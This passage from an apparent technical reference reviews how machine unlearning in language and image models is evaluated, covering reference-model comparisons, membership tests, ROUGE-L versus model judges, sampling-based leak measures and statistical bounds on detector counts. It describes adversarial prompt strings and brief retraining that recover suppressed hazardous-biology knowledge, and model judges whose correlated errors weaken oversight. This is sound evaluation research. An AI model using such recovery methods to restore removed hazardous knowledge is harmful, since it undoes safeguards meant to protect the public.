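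Forget quality also depends on which answers the test uses. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two authors. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like a large improvement. But the edited model still recited the original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. With the original wording in place of the paraphrase, the score fell to −31.05. (An exact test on 40 questions can't go below about −22.7, so that figure probably comes from an approximation.)

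### Comparing what the models generate

Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which replaces the fixed answers with the models' own outputs. For a prompt c, let p_ref(x | c) and p_edit(x | c) be the probabilities that the reference and edited models give to an output x. Then

FADE = average over the reference model's outputs of log [p_ref(x | c) / p_edit(x | c)]
  + average over the edited model's outputs of log [p_edit(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)]

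Suppose the reference model answers "dentist" half the time and "photographer" half the time, while the edited model answers "dentist" 90% of the time. The first term is 0.51 and the second 0.37, so FADE is 0.88. Identical models score 0, and there is no upper limit. Two reference models trained with different random seeds don't score exactly 0, so their score is the realistic target for the edited model.

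Calculating exact likelihoods for image generators takes too much computation to be practical. Cho and colleagues estimate them by adding noise to an image and measuring how well each model predicts the noise. They take the model with the smaller error to give the image a higher likelihood.

For text, they tested five unlearning methods on the fictitious authors, sampling 100 answers per question. No method brought the edited model nearly as close to a reference model as two reference models were to each other, and two methods moved it further away as unlearning went on. When asked about the profession of an author's father, the reference models gave plausible answers, such as videographer or dermatologist. The IHL method had nearly perfect forget quality for 20 authors, but a model edited with it repeated the word "the". Another edited model sometimes answered that its understanding didn't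 cover the subject, which could reveal that somebody had removed something.

For images, they compared models on the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. These are the results for Van Gogh, where the first row compares two reference models:

| Model | Images not classified as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Second reference model | 99% | 1.9 |
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
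| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |

Every edit moved the model further from the reference models, which never learned the material. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the reference models produced a consistent but wrong style, with brown and blue colours and wavy backgrounds. Models edited with ESD and EDiff produced pictures with no particular style. That result is acceptable for someone who only wants a generator that doesn't imitate Van Gogh.

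The reference models here are also imperfect. Cho and colleagues made them by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images in other styles. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned Van Gogh's style from its training data, and fine-tuning may have hidden the style without removing it.

A model can also have a low FADE even though it has forgotten little. In *TILDE*'s comparison of eleven methods, UCE scored 138 for erased styles, close to the best score of 130, but a model judge classified only 29% of UCE's images as having lost the style. The figure for CA, an older method, was 86%, but its FADE was worse, at 152. A model that an edit changes very little can stay fairly close to the reference because the original model and the reference have so much in common.

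### A game of telling models apart

FADE measures how far apart two models are. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, instead ask whether an adversary can identify the edited one. Their game has five steps:

1. A challenger trains an original model on a dataset that the adversary chose.
2. The adversary sees the model and picks the examples to forget.
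3. The challenger unlearns those examples, and separately retrains a model without them.
4. The challenger tosses a coin to decide the order, then hands over both models.
5. The adversary guesses which model is the edited one.

An unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary can tell the edited model from one that never learned the material with accuracy more than negligibly above 50%. In one version of this test the adversary gets the models' weights, and in the other it gets only their answers.

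Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. "Bad teacher" trains the model to treat the forgotten images as an untrained network would. Amnesiac unlearning tries to reverse the training updates that used those images, and SSD weakens the weights most closely tied to the images. The fourth is a certified unlearning method.

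The adversary used two scores. One estimates whether the forgotten images were in a model's training data. The other measures how far a model's answers on noisy copies of those images differ from the original model's answers. The adversary guessed correctly in more than 60% of the 128 trials for each number of forgotten images, and in all 128 when a whole class was forgotten. In a separate test of the certified method, the second score was enough to identify the edited model every time at all five noise levels.

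These successes don't show that the edited models remembered the images. The second score works because an edited model stays much closer to the original than a retrained one does. This is probably because two networks with different random starts disagree about many images, whatever their training data, while an edited model keeps most of the original's quirks. The first score often worked because several methods had suppressed the signs of training more than retraining would.

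Brimhall and colleagues prove a stricter set of results. If training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can pass the comparison, because an adversary who has the original model and knows the method can run the unlearning and check whether the result exactly matches the model being tested. This works even if the edit has removed every trace of the forgotten examples. If training isn't random, the method must reproduce the retrained model exactly. Both proofs depend on access to the original model, which an outsider may not have.

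Another method leaves the model unchanged and adds random noise to its answers. To pass, this method would need enough noise to hide the effect of removing any set of training examples, including the entire training set. The model would then be no more useful than an untrained one. This result doesn't cover methods that add noise during training.

An adversary in this game is also a detector, but it looks for any difference between two models rather than for a particular concept. Its failure is therefore limited evidence, like that of the classifiers in the embedding experiments, because a different adversary might still succeed.

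### Was this example in the training data?

A membership test asks a narrower question: whether a particular example was ever in the training data. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, introduced one called RULI. It trains many extra models, called shadow models (90 in the CIFAR-10 tests). Some learn the example and then unlearn it. Others never see it, but unlearn other examples. RULI records how confident each model is about the example and fits a smooth distribution to each group. It then takes the real edited model's confidence and calculates

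Λ = p(confidence | learned, then unlearned) / p(confidence | never seen)

A ratio above 1 suggests that the model once learned the example. A second ratio uses models retrained without the example and with no unlearning at all, to test whether an answer comes from an edited model or a retrained one. The table shows how often each test was right, where guessing would give 50%:

| Method | Did the model once learn the example? | Edited or retrained? |
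|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| Scrub | 65.5% | 67.4% |

The ℓ1-sparse method removes the smallest weights and then retrains the model on the data it should keep. It is fairly hard to tell which examples the resulting model had learned, but easy to tell that it has been edited. Someone who saw only the 81.1% figure might have wrongly concluded that the model remembered a great deal.

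The choice of examples affects the result as much as the choice of method. RULI was 51.75% accurate on random examples against Scrub, which trains the model to move away from its old answers on the forgotten data. When Naderloui and colleagues mixed strongly memorised examples with ordinary ones in the material to forget, RULI was about 68% accurate on the memorised ones. An audit of random examples could therefore miss the people whose data is most exposed.

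*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) also frames the membership test as a game, and splits the data at random into examples to keep, to forget and to hold back for testing. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests whole groups of examples using HSIC, the same measure of dependence that Obliviator reduces. Its experiments start with retrained models, where the right answers are known, and then move to edited ones. An auditor should likewise check any new membership test on retrained models first.

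Like certified unlearning, these tests cover only the listed examples, so none of them can certify that a concept is gone.

### When the target itself is uncertain

Matching a reference model may be impossible for some methods, however well they remove knowledge. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages, varying only when the safety stage came. They then used the same procedure to unlearn that stage from each version. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the trained refusals by 14.9 when the safety stage had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last.

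Without the safety stage, all four versions have the same three stages in the same order, so they share one reference model. A method that ignores the order of training can't be relied on to reach it from all four starting points. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. If Δ₀ is the difference between the weights of two versions before unlearning, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

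Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the step size and the forgotten examples. The two versions' predictions eventually grow apart exponentially, so both can't stay close to the same reference. The proof doesn't cover methods that also train on the data to be kept.

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) point out in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that a test for any difference can reject a successful edit because of harmless variation. Their relative test instead checks whether the edited model's outputs are closer to those of the retrained model or the original. This tolerates more variation, but a ruined model could be far from both and still pass because it is slightly further from the original. An auditor would have to report both distances as well as the verdict.

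### Alike but not ignorant

The comparison can also fail in the other direction, because two models can give the same answers even though one of them still has the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (100 million parameters) on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical.

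Next they trained both models on Korean. The imitator learned it much faster than the reference, so it had kept something useful that its outputs didn't show. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The pattern was the same in an arithmetic test, where the aim was to remove knowledge of multiplication and division. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore compare how fast the edited and reference models relearn the material, as well as their outputs before relearning.

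An edited model that perfectly matches the reference model may still be able to produce the concept. Suppose a developer removes every picture of a winged horse from the training data. A reference model that has seen horses and birds may still draw one when someone asks for a horse with wings. The comparison would then pass an edited model that draws the same picture and fail one that never draws a winged horse, while a test for the concept's absence would do the opposite.

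A retrained model can also correctly classify individual examples it was not trained on. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Naderloui and colleagues, the retrained model got 59.5% of the forgotten images right because it had learned from similar ones. A model edited with NegGrad+ got 81.0% right. If the certificate is for equivalence to the retrained model, the target is 59.5%, and a model that got every forgotten image wrong would be further from it than NegGrad+ was.

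### When a reference model is worth its cost

A developer who can afford to retrain the full model has little reason to certify the edited one, because they could release the retrained model instead. Reference models are therefore most useful for testing unlearning methods at small scale. If a method can't match the reference for 200 invented authors or a small image classifier, nobody should assume it will for a large model. Success at small scale is weaker evidence than failure. In *TOFU*, for instance, the model learns about the invented authors in its last stage of training. Yu and colleagues usually found unlearning slowest for material learned at that stage, so facts from pretraining may respond differently.

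Membership tests add further computation because they need many shadow models. Naderloui and colleagues demonstrated RULI on language models as small as 70 million parameters, and they warn that testing individual examples may be impractical for large models.

This comparison is worth the effort when someone has asked for particular data to be deleted, because what they want is close to equivalence with a model that never saw the data, and the material to leave out is already listed. It takes the least compute when the data was added in a late fine-tuning stage and the developer kept a copy of the model from before that stage. The developer can then repeat the stage without the data to get a reference model, and repeat it again with another random seed to see how much two such models normally differ. These reference models can also serve as controls for textual inversion and the other strong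 probes.

No such list exists for nudity, so to certify that an image generator won't draw it, the money would be better spent paying people to label the edited model's images.

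## Judging answers from language models after unlearning

An auditor checks whether a language model has forgotten a fact by asking about it and deciding whether the answer contains the fact. Suppose the fact is that Bridget Bishop was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. The edited model might name her, name someone else, refuse to answer, produce random characters, or refuse but still mention her. Most auditors classify such answers with a word-overlap score, a multiple-choice test or a model judge.

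### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides the length of that series by the number of words in the reference. Other versions divide by the length of the answer, or combine the two. TOFU and several other unlearning benchmarks use ROUGE-L and count a low score as forgetting.

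Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, scored three answers against the reference "The capital of France is Paris":

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Contains the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | yes |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | yes |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | no |

The top answer shares three of the reference's six words, "capital of France". The software treats "The" and "the" as different words. The middle answer contains the fact but scores only one in six, so the fact would pass as forgotten. "France" comes before "Paris" in both sentences, but the comma after "France" stops the software from matching it. The Marseille answer gets the city wrong and reveals nothing, but it would count as a leak because it repeats the wording of the question.

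This kind of false alarm is more likely when the reference answers are long. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out that TOFU's answers are wordy, so a model can match the usual sentence pattern without knowing the fact. In MUSE, a benchmark built on books and news articles, many answers are a single word, so there is less of a pattern to match.

### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice test avoids comparing sentences. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, offers four answers to each question. The auditor can take the letter to which the model gives the highest probability, take the answer whose full text has the highest average log probability, or let the model write its answer freely.

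These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find a string of text that would bring back an edited model's knowledge of biology when placed before each question. With that string, the model got 53.9% of the questions right when answering by letter but only 26.3% when writing its answers freely.

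After the edited models were trained a little further, their accuracy recovered to about the original model's level when measured by answer letter. It didn't recover when measured by the full text of the answer, especially for NPO, a method that trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely than they were before the edit. Another test searched for the shortest string that would produce the right answer, and counted a success if the string was short enough. NPO lowered the success rate when the right letter had to be the model's top choice among all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), but raised it above the original model's when the model had to write out the answer. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one tested only letters and the other tested only written answers.

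Yes-or-no questions are even worse, because a model can get half of them right by guessing. Singh and colleagues found many in TOFU, such as whether an invented author's books are available in other languages. If the auditor asks such a question in ten different ways and counts any right answer as a leak, a model that guesses independently each time will almost always fail.

### Asking a model judge

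Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge receives the question, the right answer and the edited model's reply, and marks the reply correct or incorrect. A refusal that still mentions the key name should count as correct.

They also made the questions harder to evade. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, they asked each question in nine other wordings. They then asked each version again after three sample questions and answers on other topics, which encourage the model to answer. They counted a fact as remembered if the judge accepted any reply. The table gives results for five editing methods. JensUn, their own method, trains the model to reply "No idea". GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forgotten material with ordinary training on the rest, and DPO trains the model to prefer a different answer over the original.

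| Method | ROUGE-L (× 100) | Judge, original question | Judge, any rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 1.8 | – | 6.1% |
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 0.0% | 22.1% |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| Gradient ascent (mild setting) | 34.6 | 40.5% | 68.7% |

GradDiff has the best ROUGE-L score, just ahead of JensUn, but JensUn is far ahead in the last column. Singh and colleagues present this as a change in the ranking when their evaluation replaces ROUGE. But the judge found no leaks from GradDiff on the original questions, so the 22.1% comes entirely from the rewordings. Replacing ROUGE-L with the judge, without adding rewordings, reverses a different pair: DPO beats NPO on ROUGE-L, but NPO beats DPO when the judge scores the original questions. Adding the rewordings puts DPO ahead again. For these models, rewording the questions mattered more than replacing ROUGE-L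 with the judge.

Six people checked 360 of the judge's verdicts. They saw the question, the right answer, the model's reply and the verdict, and decided whether the verdict was correct. Their decisions were unanimous on 96.7% of the samples, and pairs of annotators agreed 97.8% of the time on average. Singh and colleagues cite these figures to conclude that the judge agrees closely with people, but the figures measure how well the people agreed with one another, and a unanimous decision could be that the verdict was wrong.

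Showing people the judge's verdict also makes them more likely to accept it. The sample may have been easy to judge too, because several of the edited models mostly refused or repeated a single token, and such replies clearly contain no name. Vague, partly right or reworded answers are harder to judge, and a random sample may contain few of them. A stronger check would hide the verdict, as with the image labelling described earlier, and report recall and specificity separately.

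The judge's specificity on refusals seems excellent. JensUn's model gave 30 replies to each of 100 historical questions, including the one about Bridget Bishop, and the judge accepted none of the 3,000. If the judge wrongly accepted even one such reply in 500, it would almost certainly have accepted some of these. The result doesn't cover confident wrong answers, which are easier to mistake for right ones, and it provides no evidence about recall.

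### Scoring the refusal instead of the leak

A judge can also measure the wrong thing. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRU, a method that trains models to reason about whether a question falls within the material to forget and, if so, to refuse politely. The judge, DeepSeek-reasoner, rated each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance, rejection and helpfulness, and the average of the three is the "unlearning quality". These are the results for hazardous biology, where RMU is a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forgotten material. The last column appears to be the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets wrong.

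| Model | Judge's unlearning quality | WMDP questions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | – |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 76.0% |
| RMU | 1.9 | 68.8% |
| TRU | 7.0 | 67.3% |

GradDiff's model does about as well as random guessing on the multiple-choice test, yet the judge scores it below the original model, which hasn't forgotten anything. It scores so low because it replies with rows of slashes and asterisks, even when asked when the State of Israel was founded. These replies are useless, but they don't reveal the knowledge. TRU's model gives excellent refusals but still does somewhat better than guessing on the test. The judge's score is sensible for deciding which model to offer to the public, but certifying that the knowledge is absent requires a judge that checks for that knowledge. The certificate can report unusable replies separately, as with ruined images.

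People can also see a leak where there is none. Liao and colleagues asked a model edited with NPO about a type of bacterial secretion system. When they asked in English, it produced meaningless characters. When they asked in Spanish, it replied in fluent English. They concluded that the Spanish question still brought out the same knowledge. But the reply they print describes a woman's operation to remove tumours and never mentions secretion systems. The edit affected the two versions of the question differently, which is a good reason to test further with Spanish questions, but the example doesn't show that the model remembers the answer.

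### Testing the scores on models whose knowledge is known

Dorna and colleagues tested the measurements themselves. They trained 60 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, using TOFU's invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers knew which copies had learned about them.

Thirty copies learned about all 200 authors, including the 20 that an edited model would have to forget. The material on those 20 was either the original questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other thirty copies learned only about the remaining 180 authors. Some of these also trained on wrong answers to the questions about the missing 20, or on biographies of real celebrities, so a score couldn't succeed just by detecting which models had trained on text in the style of the answers. Within each group, the researchers varied the learning rate and the length of training.

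A good score should be higher for a model that has the knowledge than for one that doesn't. Dorna and colleagues call this faithfulness and measure it by AUROC. Pairing each model that has the knowledge with each one that doesn't gives 900 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.79 means that the model without the knowledge scores higher in about 189 of them.

They also wanted scores to remain stable in two tests on several hundred edited models. In the relearning test, they trained an edited model and a reference model on the forgotten material for the same short time and calculated

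rise in the reference model's score ÷ rise in the edited model's score

with a maximum of 1. A low value means that the edited model recovered much faster, so the original score may have missed some knowledge. In the compression test, they stored the model's weights less precisely, which can bring forgotten answers back, and divided the score before compression by the score after it, again with a maximum of 1. (One passage in the paper implies the opposite order, which wouldn't fit its own description of the test.) The stability column combines the two results, and the last column combines stability with faithfulness.

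| Score | Faithfulness | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE on paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength did best of the 12 scores tested. It measures how little of the right answer the auditor has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model can finish a 20-token answer after the first five tokens, its extraction strength is 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the right tokens before each one. The truth ratio, here a version of TOFU's measure that compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, separated the two groups best but was less stable.

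How much stability matters depends on what the certificate covers. If an edited model never gives the answer but relearns it quickly, a score based only on its answers correctly shows that they don't contain the fact. Low stability is a fault only if the certificate also covers what the model could recover.

None of the 12 scores tested so far uses a model judge, although researchers increasingly prefer such judges to ROUGE. One could easily be added to the test. The judge would read all 60 models' answers to the 400 questions about the 20 authors, and the researchers would check whether it accepted more answers from the models that had learned about those authors. A judge that accepted any fluent answer of the right type, such as any plausible profession for an author's father, would accept about as many answers from the models trained on wrong facts. Its AUROC would then be much lower,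 however closely it agreed with other judges.

A judge could pass by separating the two groups perfectly and still miss an edited model that remembers three facts out of 400, because the 30 models with the knowledge had learned all 20 authors thoroughly. To measure how often the judge detects such faint traces, researchers would need to add models that had learned only a few of the facts, or learned them briefly.

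The choice of scores also affects which unlearning method looks best. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by combining scores for forgetting, usefulness and privacy. They measured privacy by how similar a model was to a reference model in membership tests. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, came first and GradDiff came last. When they left out privacy, GradDiff came first and SimNPO sixth. GradDiff suppresses the answers so strongly that the model no longer resembles one that never learned them, which matters for a certificate of equivalence but not for one of absence.

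### What agreement between judges shows

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that other judges agree with it. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which examples to forget and which to keep. A model judge rated the edited models' replies on six scales, and two more judges rated a subset. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but can handle more than two judges and numerical ratings. Agreement was strong on five scales. It was lower on the sixth, which measured how far a reply departs from the original answer, so people inspected those ratings.

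When two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on an answer, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 6% of answers, their error rates add up to at least 6%. But their agreement on the other 94% puts no upper limit on their errors, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain the forgotten fact, and 40 of those reword it in a way that neither judge recognises. If both judges flag only the other ten, they agree on every answer and have a perfect alpha, but each has a recall of only 20%.

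Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. These studies didn't test unlearning, so they don't show how often two judges miss the same leak, but they make it unsafe to assume that judges from different companies fail independently. As with image detectors, a second judge adds little if it misses the same cases as the first.

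Singh and colleagues tried a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, from the same family as the first. It scored the original model at 77% instead of 76% and RMU at 13% instead of 12%. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one version, but it is weak evidence that either version is right.

Liao and colleagues had a more specific worry, because DeepSeek-reasoner wrote the refusals used to train their models and then judged the results. They repeated the training with refusals written by two other models, and the scoring with a second judge:

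| Model that wrote the refusals | Judged by DeepSeek-reasoner | Judged by Qwen3-plus |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 5.90 | 5.46 |
| Qwen3-plus | 6.32 | 5.85 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 5.78 | 5.22 |

Both judges scored the second row higher by almost the same amount, 0.42 and 0.39. If each judge favoured refusals in its own style, DeepSeek-reasoner would have given the first row relatively high marks, so this is good evidence against that form of circularity. But every model in the table uses TRU, so the comparison doesn't test whether TRU's lead over other methods comes from a scoring system that rewards polite, reasoned refusals. Both judges used the same criteria, so both would reward such refusals.

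In *GRACE*, too, a judge and a simpler score gave different results. The paper compared three ways of choosing examples. On a measure that combines ROUGE-L with the probability of the forgotten answers, they differed by at most 0.012 for any unlearning method, but the judge ranked the GRACE method significantly worse than the other two for leaking answers. Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that all three forget equally well. They may be right, because a ranking doesn't show how large the difference is. But ROUGE-L can miss a reworded leak, and almost all the scores were above 0.95 out of 1, which left little room for a difference to appear. To settle the question, people would have to read the replies that the judge counted as leaks.

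### Tests that supply the answer

Feng and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that some tests add the very knowledge they are meant to detect. One common test trains the edited model briefly on material it was allowed to keep. If the forgotten answers return, researchers usually conclude that the model had never lost them. Feng and colleagues describe one case in which training on just five such examples raised a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%. The original model had scored 64.4%.

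To see whether training alone could raise a score, Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They then trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. This model was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about the authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. The model may have learned what a right answer in this set tends to look like. The same training could raise an edited model's score without recovering any forgotten fact.

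They make a similar argument about the strings that automated searches place before a question. Each of 100 tokens comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying the right choice for 55% of 1,300 questions with four options takes about

1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string could in principle contain all the answers that the model got right. But the search used fewer than ten examples, and it couldn't store answers that it had no access to.

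Their experiment is more convincing than the calculation. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test until it had memorised the questions, then used seven of them to find a string that worked well on that copy. When they placed the string before the questions given to the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string might instead have helped the model use what it already knew, or changed how it chose between answer letters. Searching for a prompt can therefore raise the score of an unedited model, so a similar rise in an edited model doesn't prove that the edit failed.

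They propose two principles. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little information as possible to the model, and that researchers should declare a limit on how much it adds. Downstream task awareness means that the test should cover the ways people will use the model, with separate results for each format. They also recommend memorisation tests as one-sided evidence. If a very short prompt makes the model produce a long passage it was supposed to forget, the passage must still be largely in the model, but failure to find such a prompt proves little.

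If an auditor rewords a question to include part of the answer, a judge that sees only the correct answer and the model's reply may credit the model with remembering information that the auditor supplied. The auditor should therefore show the judge the full prompt, and run the same prompts on a reference model if there is one.

### One answer or many

Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually choose at random according to the probabilities. Suppose an edited model answers "No idea" 95% of the time and "Bridget Bishop" 5% of the time. Greedy decoding produces only "No idea", but someone who asks repeatedly will soon get the name. If each answer reveals the fact with probability q, the chance that at least one of k answers does is

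1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 5%, this is 40% for ten answers and 99.4% for a hundred.

*Leak@k* (2025) introduces a measure of how likely forgotten knowledge is to reappear in k answers drawn from a model. In its tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, almost all existing unlearning methods leaked knowledge under ordinary random sampling, even when greedy answers suggested success. A certificate based on one greedy answer per question therefore applies only to greedy decoding.

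An auditor can estimate the risk without drawing a fresh set of answers for every k. If c of n sampled answers contain the fact, the chance that a random k of them include at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four leaks in 200 answers, someone who draws 50 has about a 69% chance of seeing one.

Sampling more answers also gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag one, just as generating more images per prompt does for an image detector. People should read the flagged answers, which are usually few, before counting them as leaks.

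A correctly flagged answer may still be a lucky guess. A model that never learned an author's genre might correctly guess historical fiction once in 20 tries, which gives it the same 99.4% chance of being right at least once in a hundred. The auditor can ask for details that are harder to guess, such as full names and exact dates, and draw the same number of answers from a reference model. If the edited model and the reference model both give the right genre in 5% of their answers, the edited model's correct answers aren't evidence that it retained the information.

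## Turning detector counts into a bound on what remains

After Zhu repaired a UCE model, NudeNet flagged none of 1,500 new images. The model may still produce nudity, because even a perfect detector would flag none of 1,500 images 47% of the time if one in every 2,000 contained nudity on average. The count puts an upper bound on how often the detector would flag this model's images, and an auditor who knows what fraction of nude images the detector misses can convert that into a bound on how often the model produces nudity.

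### From no flags to a flag rate

If the detector flags a share q of the model's images in the long run, the chance of no flags in n independent images is (1 − q)^n. The exact one-sided 95% bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector flags none of n images, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the flag rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,500 images this is 0.1995%, or about 3 in 1,500. The shortcut 3/n, called the rule of three, approximates the bound for any large sample with no flags. Zhu reports 0.25% for the same count because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula. Either figure is correct if it is labelled in the certificate as one-sided or two-sided.

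When there are a few flags, the exact bound is the q at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5%:

| Flags in 1,500 images | One-sided 95% bound on the flag rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% |
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 0.42% |
| 5 | 0.70% |

The Falconsai classifier flagged two of the same 1,500 images, so its bound is 0.42%.

These bounds apply only to the prompts and settings that produced the images. Zhu rotated through four prompts, all plain requests for nudity, so the 0.2% limit applies to the average over all four. Each prompt produced about 375 images, so the limit for any one prompt is 0.8%.

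The auditor also has to count independent results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false signals from 20 components. This gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, below a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance. Splitting the results further gives 0 in 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this limit as descriptive only. Similarly, an auditor who generates many images from a few prompts should not count every image as separate evidence about prompts in general.

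### Allowing for what the detector misses

The 0.2% limits the flag rate, and nudity could be more common than flags. If p is the true share of images with nudity, the detector flags at least p × recall of all images, whatever its specificity. So

p ≤ bound on the flag rate / recall

Nobody has measured NudeNet's recall on the repaired model's images, but recall figures for other detectors show how much the bound depends on it. With the 79% recall that Xiang and colleagues measured for their stricter nudity judge, the bound becomes 0.25%. With the 35% that Chen and colleagues measured for CLIP on violent images, it becomes 0.57%.

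The 79% recall is itself an estimate, based on 15 of only 19 images, so the auditor should divide by its lower confidence limit instead. If the limits on the flag rate and recall each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can use 97.5% for each. The flag rate is then at most 0.246%, recall is at least 54%, and the bound on nudity is 0.45%, more than twice the figure the auditor started with.

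A detector that caught all ten labelled examples could still have a true recall as low as 74% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10)). *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by drawing 200,000 plausible combinations of flag rate, recall and specificity and calculating the corrected result for each. It does this even when the detector missed nothing in the sample.

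The recall has to be measured on the edited model's own outputs. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes experiments in which three vision-language models unlearned harmful answers. Three people labelled replies without knowing which model had written them or whether it had undergone unlearning. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, missed 49% of the unsafe replies overall but 74% of those written after unlearning, which often complied only partly. With no flags in 1,500 replies, a recall of 51% would give a bound of 0.39%, and 26% would give 0.77%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that auditors can in principle reuse a judge's measured recall and specificity for other models if the judge behaves the same way on all of them. The Llama Guard result is a good reason not to assume that a judge will behave the same way after unlearning.

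Dividing by recall gives no bound if recall could be zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations with a food-ordering assistant in which the assistant's built-in model judge flagged nothing, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. Generating more conversations for that judge to score wouldn't have helped.

### When there are many flags

If there are only a few flags, people can check all of them. The auditor then looks up the exact bound for the number they confirm and divides it by the lower limit of recall. With hundreds of flags, the auditor can use the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the flag-rate formula from the start of this reference:

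p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Before the repair, NudeNet flagged 16.4% of the UCE model's images. If recall is 90% and specificity 99%, the corrected rate is 0.154 / 0.89, or 17.3%. If recall is 98% and specificity 95%, it is 0.114 / 0.93, or 12.3%. Zhu gives these two figures as the ends of a range, using assumed error rates. If recall were 50% and specificity 99%, the corrected rate would be 31%.

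The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For MHSC, which found only 16% of horror images, the denominator (recall plus specificity minus 1) is 0.134, so one extra flag per 100 images raises the estimate by about 7.5 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the method assumes the judge does better than random guessing. If it doesn't, the denominator is zero or negative.

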